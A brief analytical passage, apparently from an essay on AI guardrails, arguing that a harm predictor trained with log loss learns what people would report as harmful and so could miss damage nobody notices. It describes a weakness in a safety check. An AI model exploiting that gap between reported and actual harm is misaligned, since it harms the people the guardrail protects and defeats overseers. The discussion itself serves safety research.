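Even a predictor with no goals may not provide the probability of harm that the guardrail needs. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, a collection of short maxims, observes that building a strong predictive model is easier than understanding the concepts it uses, because good forecasts don't require readable hypotheses. Log loss trains a model to forecast recorded data, which include harm only as people have labeled or described it. The model therefore learns to predict what people would report as harmful, and could miss damage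 that nobody would notice.
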